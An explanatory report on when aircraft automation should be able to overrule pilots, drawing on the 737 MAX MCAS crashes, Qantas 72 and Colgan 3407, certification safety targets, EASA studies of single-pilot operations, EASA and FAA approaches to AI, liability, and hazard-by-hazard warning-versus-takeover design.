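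Individual accidents give a better idea of what current machines cannot do. *The Contributions of Human Operators to Safety and Risk Mitigation* (Sarter, Panesar and Bhardwaj, 2023), an FAA-sponsored study, examines 14 accidents in which the crew prevented a worse outcome. In one, at Sioux City, a United DC-10 lost all its hydraulic controls. The crew steered it by varying the thrust of the two remaining engines, and 184 of the 296 people on board survived. No automatic system on an airliner at the time could have done this. NASA later automated the technique and landed an MD-11 with a computer controlling it through engine thrust alone, but airlines never adopted the system.

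In another of the 14 cases, automation made an emergency worse. In 1991, ice broke off the wings of a Scandinavian Airlines MD-81 just after take-off from Stockholm and damaged both engines. The captain reduced thrust on one of them, but an automatic system that the crew did not know about increased it again, which worsened the damage. Both engines failed, but the crew landed in a field and everyone survived.

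Some cases are difficult to count. In 2001, an Air Transat A330 developed a fuel leak over the Atlantic. The crew did not recognise it and fed fuel from the good side of the aircraft to the leaking side. Both engines ran out of fuel, and the crew glided the aircraft to the Azores and landed with no deaths. A researcher could record this flight as a pilot error, a pilot save or both. Automation that detected the leak early might have prevented the emergency, but it might not have been able to fly the glide.

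Sarter and colleagues conclude that even advanced aircraft will probably still need pilots because of hidden hardware and software faults. Their cases support this, but they chose them because the crews had succeeded, so the cases cannot show how often crews succeed. In *Human Factors and Automation Interaction*, Abbott, the FAA's chief adviser on cockpit human factors, asks how engineers can automate the ways pilots keep flights safe if nobody knows all of them. Even if a machine could have fewer accidents overall without copying everything a pilot does, predicting its accident rate would still require knowing which accidents pilots now prevent.

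### MCAS and the 737 MAX

The 737 MAX crashes are the clearest modern example of pilots having to counter dangerous automation. The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted higher and further forward. At a high angle of attack, the engine housings produce extra lift, which makes the control column easier to pull as the aircraft nears a stall. Certification rules don't allow this, because a pilot could pull too far without noticing. Boeing therefore added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that pushed the nose down.

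The original version worked as follows:

1. MCAS could act only when the autopilot was off and the flaps were up.
2. It read the angle of attack from one sensor. The aircraft had two, but the software did not compare them.
3. If the reading was too high, MCAS moved the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees over about nine seconds, lowering the nose.
4. The pilots could stop and reverse this movement with the electric trim switches on the control wheel. If the reading was still too high five seconds after they released the switches, MCAS acted again.

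On earlier 737s, pulling back on the column interrupted automatic nose-down trim. Pulling back did not stop MCAS, which Boeing had designed to work while a pilot was doing so.

Boeing assumed that pilots would treat an unwanted activation as a runaway stabiliser, a fault that already had a procedure. It expected them to hold the nose up, reverse the movement with the trim switches and then use two cutout switches to disconnect the electric trim motor. It also expected them to begin responding within about four seconds. But when its engineers tested pilots' responses in a simulator, they moved the stabiliser without reproducing the other alerts that a failed sensor would set off.

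On October 29, 2018, Lion Air flight 610 took off with its left angle-of-attack sensor reading about 21 degrees too high. The control column started shaking at takeoff, and the pilots' airspeed and altitude displays disagreed. Once the flaps were up, MCAS began pushing the nose down. The captain reversed it more than 20 times with the trim switches but never used the cutout switches. He then handed control to the first officer, who used the trim switches too briefly to undo each activation. The aircraft dived into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

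The crew who had flown the same aircraft the night before had used the cutout switches and landed safely. A third pilot riding in the cockpit could help. The captain left the constant shaking of the column and the use of the switches out of the maintenance log, and the next crew took off without this information. His omission left a gap in the statistics, and a full report might also have kept the aircraft on the ground.

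After the crash, Boeing and the FAA reminded airlines about the cutout switches. On March 10, 2019, the crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 used them and still lost the aircraft. Shortly after take-off, the left sensor's reading jumped to about 75 degrees. MCAS pushed the nose down, and the crew disconnected the electric trim before fully reversing the movement. They had to move the stabiliser with a hand-turned wheel, but the engines were still near take-off thrust, and the aircraft was flying so fast that the force of the air on the tail made the wheel too hard to turn. The electric trim came back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. All 157 people on board died.

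US investigators later argued that the crew had contributed to the accident by not reducing thrust and not using the electric trim enough. They may be right, but Boeing's design required a crew to recognise the fault among several misleading alerts, carry out the procedure in the right order and control the aircraft's speed, all within a few minutes of take-off.

Regulators grounded the MAX for about 20 months. Boeing's redesigned software compares both angle-of-attack sensors and disables MCAS if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. MCAS now acts only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high, and it cannot move the stabiliser further than the pilots can counteract by pulling back on the column. Boeing also fixed an alert that should have warned crews when the sensors disagreed, and regulators required simulator training. Most of these changes make MCAS less likely to activate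 wrongly, or less dangerous when it does, so the flight depends less on the pilots overriding it perfectly.

MCAS acted on false data on three known airline flights, and the crew regained lasting control on one of them. The override was clearly worth having, since all three aircraft would probably have crashed without it, but comparing two sensors would have been a much better safeguard.

### Qantas flight 72

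On October 7, 2008, a Qantas Airbus A330 was flying from Singapore to Perth at 37,000 feet with 315 people on board. Three separate units supplied its flight control computers with data such as speed and angle of attack. One of them began sending brief spikes of false data, and the autopilot disconnected.

Unlike MCAS, the Airbus computers compared several sensors. If one angle-of-attack reading suddenly jumped, they ignored it and used the last good value for 1.2 seconds, then returned to current data. This worked for a single spike, or for a reading that stayed wrong long enough for the computers to reject it. But if a second spike arrived exactly 1.2 seconds after the first, the computers accepted it as real.

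About two minutes after the autopilot disconnected, the flight envelope protection lowered the nose in response to a false angle-of-attack reading of around 50 degrees, far beyond a stall. The captain, who was flying by hand, pulled back on the stick at once, but the aircraft did not respond at first because its hard limits gave the protection priority over the pilot. The false command soon ended, and the captain levelled the aircraft after it had lost 650 feet. Less than three minutes later, the aircraft pitched down again and lost 400 feet.

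The movements threw people against the cabin ceiling. At least 119 were injured, 12 of them seriously. After the second event, the flight control computers dropped some of their protections, and the aircraft did not pitch down again. The crew were still receiving false stall and overspeed warnings and had no procedure that identified the faulty unit. They diverted to Learmonth, a remote airfield in Western Australia, and landed about 50 minutes after the first dive.

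The crew could not cancel the command that caused most of the injuries. Turning off the flight control computers would have removed the protection, but nobody could have diagnosed the fault and done that in two seconds. The pilots helped mainly by recovering afterwards and landing safely with a damaged and unpredictable system. The same fault might have been fatal if it had happened at 1,000 feet instead of 37,000.

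Airbus first gave crews a procedure for shutting off a unit that failed in this way, then changed the software to block repeated spikes. Australian investigators found no other case in which the flaw had made an aircraft pitch down, in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and the related A340. A fault that rare is almost impossible to find by flying the aircraft.

A Malaysia Airlines Boeing 777 had a similar fault near Perth in 2005. According to PARC/CAST, the aircraft's computers used data from an accelerometer already known to be faulty, and its manuals gave the crew no specific guidance. The false data made the autopilot raise the nose sharply. The captain disconnected the autopilot, lowered the nose and returned to Perth. This override worked because disconnecting the autopilot quickly gave the captain direct control, which the Qantas captain did not have.

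### Colgan Air flight 3407

A pilot can use the same freedom to override automation that is correct. On February 12, 2009, a Colgan Air turboprop was approaching Buffalo, New York, when its crew let the speed fall too low. The stick shaker warned them, and the autopilot disconnected. The captain pulled the control column back when he should have lowered the nose and added full power, and the aircraft stalled.

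The aircraft also had a stick pusher, which pushes the control column forward to lower the nose when the wing stalls. It activated three times, and the captain pulled against it each time. The aircraft crashed into a house, killing all 49 people on board and one person on the ground.

Both the warning and the pusher worked correctly. The crew had set a switch that raises the warning speed for flight in ice, so the stick shaker activated earlier than usual, while the aircraft was still flying fast enough to recover easily. The NTSB blamed the accident mainly on the captain's response. It also found weaknesses in his training, which had not included simulator practice with the stick pusher. The FAA has since required airlines to train pilots in full stalls and stick-pusher activations.

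A pusher too strong to overpower might not have saved the flight, because the aircraft had already stalled close to the ground. It would also be extremely dangerous if it acted on a false reading, because it would behave much like the original MCAS. A hard limit on angle of attack could have prevented the stall, as long as its sensors were working.

The Colgan and Lion Air crews both felt the control column shake, followed by a similar strong push towards the ground. Resisting the push was fatal on the Colgan flight, while the Lion Air crew died because they could not resist it for long enough. Telling pilots always to trust the automation, or always to overpower it, would have been wrong on one of these flights. The Colgan captain could have recognised the danger from his low and falling airspeed. The Lion Air pilots' airspeed displays disagreed, so they had to work out which information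 was false as well as what the aircraft was doing.

### What the cases say about overrides

An override is most useful when a pilot can tell that the machine is wrong and can stop it with one quick action. The 777 captain could do both. The Lion Air and Ethiopian crews had an override, but they had to work through misleading alerts and a complicated procedure to use it. The Qantas captain knew immediately that something was wrong but had no quick way to stop the machine. The pilot of Colgan flight 3407 had a quick and easy override but misused it.

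The cases therefore support keeping an override where sensors can fail and the pilot has independent information, but they give much less support for relying on the override to make an unsafe machine acceptable. After both the MAX and Qantas accidents, the manufacturers changed the software as well as improving pilot procedures or training.

These accidents cannot show whether good overrides outnumber bad ones. People remember them because they were unusual, and a different selection could make either pilots or machines look better.

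### Why nobody has a reliable rate

The model of overrides depends on the share of machine errors that pilots correct and the share of correct machine actions that pilots wrongly override. Neither figure is available for airliners in general.

Calculating how often pilots correct the automation when it is wrong would require a list of all the times it was wrong, including the times a pilot quietly fixed the problem. The three MCAS flights are unusual because investigators know about the save as well as the crashes. Crews corrected the machine on one of the three flights, but with so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 91%. If pilots wrongly overrode a correct machine 1% of the time, overrides would do more harm than good once the machine's error rate fell below a threshold somewhere between 1% and 54%, a range too wide to guide a design.

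The rate of wrongful overrides is hard to measure for the opposite reason. Investigators study fatal cases such as Colgan 3407 and Air France 447. In both, the pilot kept pulling back in a stall, although on Air France 447 the automation had already disconnected. But calculating a rate also requires knowing how often a stick pusher or an envelope limit acted correctly and the pilot let it work, and those flights rarely produce a public report. The figures for pilots who reject TCAS advisories are better, but they cover one system and mostly involve pilots ignoring advice rather than overpowering a machine.

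Even with a complete list of overrides, researchers would have to judge what would have happened without them. A pilot who disconnects an autopilot after a small deviation may have prevented a crash or corrected something the autopilot was about to correct. Simulators can help by replaying the event without the pilot's action, but only if engineers can reproduce the fault.

Waiting for more accidents would not solve the problem quickly. Holbrook and colleagues cite an estimate that, at a rate of one fatal accident in ten million flights, a safety change could take up to six years to show in the statistics. By then, airlines would have changed many other things, including the aircraft and the software.

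Airlines could get better evidence from data they already collect. Flight recorders log when an autopilot disconnects, when a protection activates and how the pilot moves the controls. Researchers could sample these events, including the harmless ones, but they would also need to ask crews why they acted, because the recordings cannot show whether a pilot had spotted a fault or simply wanted to fly by hand. Crews would also have to report their successes more often. Pilots and controllers told Holbrook and colleagues that people seldom do, because they see adapting to everyday problems as part of the job.

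## What regulators require before authority moves away from pilots

Regulators have to judge new cockpit automation without knowing how often pilots' overrides save or lose a flight. They usually ask whether a change would provide an equivalent level of safety, meaning flights would be at least as safe as under the current rules. The company that wants the change has to show this. If its evidence is inconclusive, the current rules stay in force.

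Under US certification rules, the FAA can approve an aircraft that does not comply with a particular design rule if other features provide an equivalent level of safety. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) applies the same idea to proposals for flying airliners with fewer pilots. It says something would have to make up for the missing pilot, such as help from the ground or a cockpit that reduces workload.

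Before approving a shift of authority from pilots to automation, regulators compare the old and new arrangements one hazard at a time, using simulators and engineering analysis. They cannot rely on accident counts, because they must approve the change before it has an accident record, and fatal airline accidents are too rare to show quickly whether safety has changed.

If a new system would prevent crashes, people may die while its developers gather the evidence regulators require. This requirement makes most sense for airliners, which are already so safe that a bad change could cause many more accidents than a good one could prevent. It is harder to justify for F-16s, whose pilots kept flying undamaged aircraft into the ground despite six warning systems.

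### How regulators set a target for catastrophic failures

For large airliners, each kind of system failure that would be catastrophic must occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. European certification guidance derives the number as follows:

1. Serious accidents used to happen about once in a million flight hours.
2. Aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them, or one in ten million hours.
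3. An aircraft might have about 100 different system failures that could be catastrophic. Sharing the total equally among them allows each one to happen once in a billion hours.

The figure of 100 was a convenient assumption, so the target divides up an acceptable risk and does not measure real failures. Designers must also ensure that no single failure can cause a catastrophe.

Less serious failures have looser targets. A "major" failure, which significantly increases the crew's workload or reduces safety margins, may happen up to once in 100,000 flight hours. The category depends partly on what pilots can do about the failure. Boeing rated an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as major because it assumed that the crew would counter it. If Boeing had rated it as catastrophic, the target would have been 10,000 times stricter, and a design that relied on a single sensor would have been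 unacceptable.

A machine usually has to meet a higher standard if the pilot cannot override it, because its designers can no longer count on the pilot to make a failure less serious.

### Why learned software is hard to assess

Regulators require a strict development process for conventional software, in which engineers write detailed requirements, trace each one to the code that implements it, and test that code. This process takes the place of an estimate of how often the software will fail, which engineers do not normally make because code does not wear out. Its faults are design mistakes that appear whenever the right conditions occur.

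Learned software is harder to check this way because it gets its behaviour from examples. No particular line of code specifies how a vision system recognises a helicopter against city lights. In a paper for a September 2026 conference of Asia-Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) notes that such software depends heavily on its training data and may be sensitive to changes in where and how people use it.

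Testing alone cannot show that the software meets the target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Engineers would need about three billion hours without such a failure to be 95% confident. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take 1,000 years to fly that many. If engineers retrained the software, they could not assume that the earlier hours still counted.

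EASA wants developers to justify their choice of training data, test the software in abnormal conditions and monitor it in service. The required effort would rise with the risk and with how much people rely on the software. Developers can also use conventional software to check a learned system's output and reject anything outside safe limits. The learned system then does not have to meet the whole safety target by itself, but the checking software must be able to detect a dangerous output.

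### The European study of flying with one pilot

European guidance lets one airline pilot nap for up to 45 minutes during cruise while the other flies. Manufacturers want one pilot to fly alone for two to two and a half hours while the other sleeps. A possible later step is to have only one pilot on board for the whole flight. EASA commissioned NLR, the Dutch aerospace centre, and its German counterpart, DLR, to study whether these arrangements could be as safe as flying with two pilots.

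In June 2025, Rutten, Zon and Roelen assessed the cruise proposal in *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*. They listed situations a crew may face, from a routine radio call to an engine failure, and asked how each would change with one pilot asleep. They drew on published research, interviews, a large survey of pilots and two simulator experiments.

Both proposals would remove a pilot but let the remaining pilot override the automation, so the study did not test whether a machine should be able to overrule a pilot. It is still relevant because a lone pilot has no colleague to question a mistaken decision to override the automation. If that pilot collapses, the machine also has to keep the aircraft safe until someone else can take over.

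### Flying the A350 alone

In *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies*, Rutten, Niedermeier and Buch (2025) tested nine crews (18 pilots) in an Airbus A350 simulator in September 2024. Each crew flew two scenarios in which the captain left the cockpit and the other pilot flew alone until something went wrong.

In the first scenario, a passenger fell ill, seemed to recover and then became critically ill, while bad weather closed Lisbon, the most likely diversion airport. Four of the nine pilots called the captain back early, and the other five waited until a doctor on board asked for an immediate landing. One pilot decided to divert to Lisbon and realised that it had closed only while briefing the captain.

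In the second scenario, one hydraulic system overheated, and another lost fluid just as the captain returned. All nine pilots switched off the correct pumps, but one accidentally disconnected the autopilot and noticed only because an alarm sounded. The pilots' median rating for mental workload while alone was 7.9 out of 10, compared with 3.0 in the medical scenario. Ratings for the hydraulic failures ranged from 0 to 10, with two pilots at each extreme.

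The procedure required captains to wait 15 minutes after the call to return before acting or helping with decisions, to allow for grogginess after sleep. In 11 of the 18 runs, captains began helping sooner. Several pilots said a fixed wait was unrealistic in an emergency. In eight runs, the pilot flying diverted before the captain had returned and completed the recovery period, and four of those crews later changed the destination.

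The experiment shows how flying alone can go wrong, but not how much more often things go wrong than with two pilots, because no crew flew the same scenarios with both pilots in the cockpit throughout. Two pilots might also have overlooked the closure of Lisbon. The captains did not sleep during their breaks, so the experiment did not test how well a newly woken pilot would perform.

### Fatigue, boredom and waking up

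A smaller experiment did let pilots sleep. In *Ancillary Report on Task 4 “Duration of sleep inertia” and Task 6*, Rutten, Fischer and colleagues (2025) tested five crews in an A320 simulator. Four of the five pilots flying alone reported high fatigue. The two who flew alone for the full two and a half hours also reported high boredom.

The conditions probably made the pilots more tired than they would be on many real flights. They arrived at three in the morning after an average of less than four hours' sleep, and those flying could not have coffee or food to stay alert. There was no comparison crew of two awake pilots, so the researchers could not tell how much of the fatigue came from being alone.

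To study sleep inertia, the grogginess that follows waking, the researchers woke the resting pilot early in three crews and simulated an engine fire about four minutes later. These crews took an average of 1.0 minutes to press the fire button. The other two crews, whose resting pilot had been awake for about an hour, took 0.9 minutes. This suggests sleep inertia caused no large delay, but five crews are too few to rule one out. One of the newly woken pilots did not feel fit to help, so the captain did both jobs. Earlier research suggests sleep inertia can last up to 35 minutes.

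### Why the cruise proposal failed the test

In the final report, Rutten and colleagues identified several problems for which they had not yet seen a clear solution:

- **Incapacitation:** In an earlier simulator study, pilots took 90 seconds on average to notice that a colleague was subtly incapacitated. No sensor yet matches a colleague's ability to do this. If cabin crew checked every 15 minutes, the average delay would be at least seven and a half minutes.
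- **Cross-checking:** A lone pilot has to check their own work and may repeat the same mistake while checking it.
- **Loss of cabin pressure:** At 35,000 feet, a pilot may have only 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness. A sleeping pilot would have to wake up, understand the danger and put on a mask in that time.
- **Toilet breaks:** Healthy pilots need one about every two hours, but the lone pilot could not leave the controls for up to two and a half.

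The researchers concluded that equivalent safety "can currently not be demonstrated". This is a weaker claim than saying that flying with one pilot during cruise is more dangerous. Manufacturers had not given them details of the systems meant to support the lone pilot, so important evidence was missing. However, a proposal fails the equivalence test when evidence of its safety is missing, just as it does when the evidence shows it is less safe.

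EASA limited its conclusion to current cockpit designs. It now plans to develop and evaluate new cockpit technology on flights with two pilots. EASA will consider using the technology to support flights with fewer pilots only if it first proves beneficial on two-pilot flights.

### One pilot for the whole flight

The second proposal is much more demanding, because there would be no sleeping colleague on board to take over. *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs* (Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025) cites US accident data from the 1980s. On scheduled airline flights, pilots became incapacitated 51 times, and the other pilot recovered the aircraft safely each time. On charter and similar flights, 32 incapacitations led to 32 deaths, all of them in aircraft with a single pilot.

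Aviation doctors use a calculation called the 1% rule, which shows how much airlines depend on the second pilot. It allows a pilot to fly in a two-pilot crew if their risk of incapacitation is no more than about 1% a year, or roughly one in a million per hour. It assumes that a tenth of flying time is critical, mainly near the ground, and that the other pilot fails to save the aircraft in 1 out of 100 incapacitations during that time:

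0.000001 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.000000001, or one fatal accident in a billion hours

Without a second pilot or automatic backup, every complete incapacitation could be fatal. To achieve the same result, automation would have to save the aircraft in at least 999 out of 1,000 cases. Confirming a failure rate that low would again take about 3,000 consecutive successes in trials that represent real emergencies.

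Rutten and colleagues conclude that an airliner with a single pilot would in practice have to be able to fly itself. The pilot would mostly monitor it and make decisions in unexpected situations, alternating between long periods of inactivity and sudden, difficult work.

Some small jets already fly with one pilot, but regulators accept a lower level of safety for small aircraft, partly because fewer people would die in a crash. Single-pilot flight in small jets therefore does not show that large airliners could fly with one pilot with equivalent safety.

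### What manufacturers and pilots' associations argue

Manufacturers argue that modern cockpits are already automated enough for one pilot to manage much of the cruise, and that new equipment can cover the remaining risks. Rutten and colleagues report that the aims Airbus presented in 2022 included detecting drowsiness, reducing workload, helping the pilot handle failures and making toilet breaks safe. The A350 trials give this argument some support. Several pilots found the hydraulic failures manageable because the aircraft's automation kept working, although they said an older Airbus would have been much harder to fly alone.

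The proposal could also give pilots more chances to sleep and let airlines carry fewer pilots on long flights, which often need extra crew so that pilots can take turns resting. But the financial benefit may depend on regulators allowing pilots to work longer shifts, and Rutten and colleagues found no sign that regulators planned to.

*The Human and the concepts of Extended Minimum Crew Operations (eMCO)* (2021), by the European pilots' association ECA, objects that the proposals put savings ahead of safety and asks why manufacturers do not put the new technology in two-pilot cockpits if it would make flying safer. This is a strong argument for introducing the technology before removing a pilot, and EASA's current plan follows that order. The technology might still eventually replace enough of what the second pilot contributes that airliners no longer need two.

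ECA also points out that first officers learn to command by flying alongside captains. Airlines with single-pilot aircraft would need another way to train captains, and a simulator comparison of one emergency would not show the effects of training them poorly.

### EASA's levels of AI

EASA is also writing rules for AI, which it classifies by how decisions are shared between people and machines. The three main levels are:

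| Level | Who decides | Who oversees |
|---|---|---|
| 1: Assistance | A person, using information or advice from the AI | The same person |
| 2: Cooperation or collaboration | The AI can make some decisions and act on them | A person supervises the AI |
| 3: Advanced automation | The AI | A person with a limited ability to intervene, or nobody in real time |

A cockpit assistant that only compares airports for a diversion would be Level 1. An AI that chose the airport and changed the route while a pilot supervised would be Level 2. EASA has also added a Level 0 for AI that processes information without interacting directly with a user or influencing a decision.

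EASA slides divide Level 3 into supervised and unsupervised automation. They leave fully autonomous AI as possible future work, if the EU AI Act's human-oversight requirements allow it.

These levels do not cover every system that can overrule a pilot. Airbus's hard limits use conventional software, which regulators certified decades before EASA wrote its AI guidance. A machine-learning system that only gives advice may therefore face new AI requirements, even though a conventional system with much more authority goes through the established certification process.

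### Where the European rules stand

EASA published its first proposed AI rules on November 10, 2025. They cover Levels 1 and 2 and set general requirements for testing AI, designing it for human users and addressing ethical concerns. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reported that EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply these requirements to specific areas of aviation.

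Public comment on the first proposal closed in March 2026. In September, Ryan reported that EASA had not yet published its responses or the second proposal.

Guidance on Level 3 is still in draft. In June, EASA (2026) released a concept paper that covers this level for the first time, including operations in which the person responsible is elsewhere or absent altogether. The paper also covers reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which uses explicit rules or knowledge. Comments closed on August 12. The draft does not permit manufacturers to remove pilots.

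Developers do not always have to wait for the final rules. EASA already applies its earlier guidance to some certification projects through special conditions, which are extra requirements for a design that existing rules do not fully cover. This lets regulators gain experience with individual systems, but each developer is less certain in advance what evidence will be enough.

### How the US approach compares

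US airlines must also have at least two pilots on each flight. The FAA uses the same one-in-a-billion target for catastrophic failures in large airliners. Its 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* sets out principles and planned work instead of draft rules. It recommends introducing AI gradually, beginning with lower-risk uses.

The FAA's roadmap mainly distinguishes software that finishes learning before it enters service from software that keeps learning during use, whereas EASA classifies AI by who decides and who oversees. Software that keeps learning is harder to certify because it may no longer behave like the version the regulator approved. The FAA also tells engineers to treat AI as a tool, not a person, so that its designers and users remain responsible for it.

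Both EASA and the FAA require developers to show that a system is safe, but EASA's levels give developers a clearer idea of how requirements might change as a machine gains authority. The FAA's approach leaves more room for case-by-case decisions, which may suit fast-changing technology but gives manufacturers less to plan around.

### Can a pilot answer for an action they could not stop?

After an accident, the pilot in command may face licence suspension by a regulator, charges from a prosecutor, and compensation claims from victims' families. Each raises a different question about machine authority.

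Punishing a pilot for an accident they could not have prevented seems unfair. Suspending the captain of Qantas flight 72, for example, would not have made the next flight safer, because any other pilot would have faced the same hard limits.

Captains already answer for some actions they do not control directly, such as those of a first officer they supervise. A pilot who understands a system and chooses to fly with it on has also accepted some of its risks. But this argument depends on the pilot having a real choice and enough information. Pilots of the first 737 MAX aircraft could not knowingly accept the risks of MCAS, because Boeing had left it out of their manual.

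A fairer division would hold pilots responsible for decisions they had the time, information and power to make. The manufacturer would be responsible for a badly designed takeover, and the airline for poor maintenance or training. Current rules on pilots in command do not explicitly divide responsibility this way. EASA tells regulators to ask who is responsible for the actions of advanced automation, and warns that placing a person "in the loop" is not enough.

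Compensation already depends less on whether the pilot was at fault. Under the Montreal Convention, which covers most international flights, the airline must pay for passengers' deaths and injuries up to a fixed limit, even if it was not at fault. It can avoid paying more than that if it proves that it and its staff were not negligent, or that someone else's negligence was the sole cause. An airline that pays can try to recover the money from the manufacturer.

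If pilots could not override a system, an airline would find it easier to argue that its crew had not been negligent. More of the cost could then fall on the manufacturer, although the airline would still be liable for its own mistakes. Costs can fall on the manufacturer even when pilots have an override. In 2021, Boeing accepted liability for compensating the families of people who died on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, a 737 MAX.

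Claims against manufacturers can be difficult because families have to prove that a complex product was defective. New EU rules make this easier for products that go on sale after December 9, 2026. The rules explicitly treat software, including AI, as a product, and let courts presume a defect in some cases where technical complexity makes it too hard to prove.

Liability can also influence design. A manufacturer that has to pay for its system's mistakes has a strong reason to make the system reliable, but it may decide not to sell a useful one if the legal risk is too high. It might also keep an override that pilots could rarely use in time, so that it can blame them after an accident. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb the blame for a system they barely control. Regulators could make it harder to shift blame this way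 by requiring manufacturers to show, in simulator tests with ordinary airline pilots, that crews can recognise a fault and use the override in time.

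## Deciding, hazard by hazard, whether to warn or to act

Whether a crew can use an override in time depends on the hazard. Pilots may have an hour to deal with a slow fuel leak but only a second or two to react to an engine failure late in the take-off run. Designers can therefore decide separately for each hazard, and even for each stage of the same hazard, whether the pilot or the machine should have authority.

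*Adaptive Automation* (Inagaki, 2003) describes three ways designers have traditionally divided tasks between pilot and machine. They give each task to whichever does it better, automate everything they can, or choose the division that costs least. Each method fixes the division permanently. Inagaki argues that designers also have to decide when each should be in control, because a pilot who normally does a task better than the machine may do it worse when tired or short of time.

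### Five tests for one hazard

A designer can apply these tests in order:

1. Compare the time available with the time a pilot needs. The available time runs from detection to the last moment at which an escape is still possible, which may come well before impact. Within it, the pilot has to notice the warning, decide what to do and act.
2. Check how trustworthy the sensors are. Before moving the controls, the computer should compare sources that are unlikely to fail together. If it has only one source, it should normally just warn.
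3. Estimate the harm of an unwanted takeover. Hard braking on a long, empty runway does little damage, but pushing the nose down just after take-off can destroy the aircraft, as MCAS did.
4. List what the pilot may know that the machine does not. Pilots can sometimes supply this information in advance, for example by switching off terrain alerts before landing at an airfield missing from the database.
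5. Consider whether the pilot may be incapacitated. If so, even a very early warning may achieve nothing.

A rough formula combines the first three tests. Suppose a share *q* of alerts are real, pilots respond too late to a share *f* of the real ones, and an unwanted takeover does *h* times as much harm as the accident. A takeover that always works then does less harm overall than a warning if:

qf > (1 − q)h

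If half of the alerts are real and pilots respond too late to 10% of those, *h* must be below 0.1 for a takeover to be worthwhile. If only 1 alert in 11 is real, the limit falls to 0.01. If the machine can wait until 99% of alerts are real, the limit rises to 9.9, so a takeover is worthwhile even if an unwanted one is as bad as the accident. The formula slightly favours warnings because it leaves out the harm pilots can cause by reacting to a false one.

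### Engine failure during take-off

Before each take-off, the crew work out a decision speed called V1. If an engine fails below V1, the standard rule is to stop. If it fails above V1, the aircraft should take off and return for an emergency landing, because too little runway remains to stop.

Near V1, the pilot has only one or two seconds to recognise the alert, analyse the situation, decide and start closing the throttles. Suppose an aircraft reaches a V1 of 145 knots while gaining 4 knots a second, and can brake at about a third of g. If the pilot starts closing the throttles two seconds late, the aircraft needs about 840 feet more runway to stop.

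Inagaki built a probability model of this decision, with three main assumptions:

- A sensor alerts the pilot to an engine failure but sometimes gives a false alert.
- The pilot may misunderstand the situation. A burst tyre or a bird strike can resemble an engine failure, and the pilot may hesitate, unable to tell whether the alert is correct.
- Wrong decisions and late decisions both cause losses, which depend on the situation.

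Inagaki then calculated the expected loss after an alert and proved that neither the pilot nor the computer should always decide. Far below V1, the pilot should have authority. When the aircraft is almost at V1, the computer should have it if the pilot might hesitate over whether the engine has failed. Between those speeds, who should have authority depends on the circumstances.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose 20% of alerts are false and the computer acts on every alert, so it is wrong 20% of the time. A pilot who decides promptly is wrong 5% of the time. Far below V1, a wrong decision causes a loss of 1 unit and a late one causes almost none, so the average loss is 0.2 for the computer and 0.05 for the pilot.

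Suppose that near V1 a wrong decision causes a loss of 10 units and a late one causes a loss of 100. The computer's average loss is now 2. The pilot's average loss is 0.5 from wrong decisions, plus 100 times the probability of hesitating. The computer therefore does better if the pilot hesitates more than 1.5% of the time.

The proof does not give a speed at which authority should shift between pilot and computer. That speed depends on how often alerts are false, how often pilots hesitate and how much harm each mistake does. V1 also depends on the aircraft's weight, so a crew that enters the wrong weight could give both themselves and the computer the wrong V1.

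A better display could help without moving the throttles. An "engine failure" message means "stop" before V1 and "go" after it, so the pilot has to interpret it under pressure. Inagaki concluded that such conventional warnings do not effectively reduce accidents in abandoned take-offs. *Decision support information for takeoff safety in the human-centered automation* (Inagaki, Takae and Moray, 1999) reports an experiment in which a "Go" or "Abort" message worked better. But "Abort" may be right when it appears and wrong by the time the pilot reacts. In a related experiment, the same researchers found that decisions were less accurate with a better display alone than when authority could pass between pilot and computer.

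Designers can also help by holding back some alerts. On some airliners, the fire bell does not ring after V1 until the aircraft reaches about 400 feet or 25 seconds have passed. By V1 the crew are committed to taking off, so an earlier bell could only distract them or tempt them to stop.

### A time budget for a terrain conflict

The FAA's terrain-warning standard distinguishes a caution, which needs immediate awareness and a later response, from a warning, which needs both immediately. Automatic takeover can be a third stage.

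Suppose an airliner is flying level at 250 knots towards a ridge whose top is 1,000 feet above it. To escape, it pulls up at 1.5g until it is climbing at 10 degrees, which takes about 4.6 seconds and gains about 170 feet. It then climbs at about 73 feet per second and needs about another 11 seconds to reach the height of the ridge. The pull-up therefore has to begin at least 16 seconds before the aircraft would hit the ridge. The computer should take over three seconds earlier, at 19 seconds, to allow for the time the controls take to respond and for errors in the map or position.

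The sequence would be:

1. At 60 seconds, a caution sounds. The crew check their position and can correct the path gently.
2. At 30 seconds, the "pull up" warning sounds. A pilot who begins the climb within five seconds clears the ridge by about 660 feet.
3. At 19 seconds, the computer checks whether the aircraft is on a safe escape path. If so, it leaves the pilot in control. If not, it flies the escape and clears the ridge by up to about 220 feet.

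The pilot has 11 seconds between the warning and the takeover, enough for most alert pilots. The machine acts only for those who have not responded adequately. But these times depend heavily on the terrain:

| Height of ridge above aircraft | Latest safe pull-up | Automatic takeover | Time for pilot after a 30-second warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 feet | 9 seconds before impact | 12 seconds before impact | 18 seconds |
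| 1,000 feet | 16 seconds before impact | 19 seconds before impact | 11 seconds |
| 2,000 feet | 30 seconds before impact | 33 seconds before impact | None |

If the system always warned 30 seconds before impact, it would have to take control before warning the pilot about the highest ridge. Designers should therefore set the warning by counting back from the last safe moment to escape, allowing the time a pilot needs to respond.

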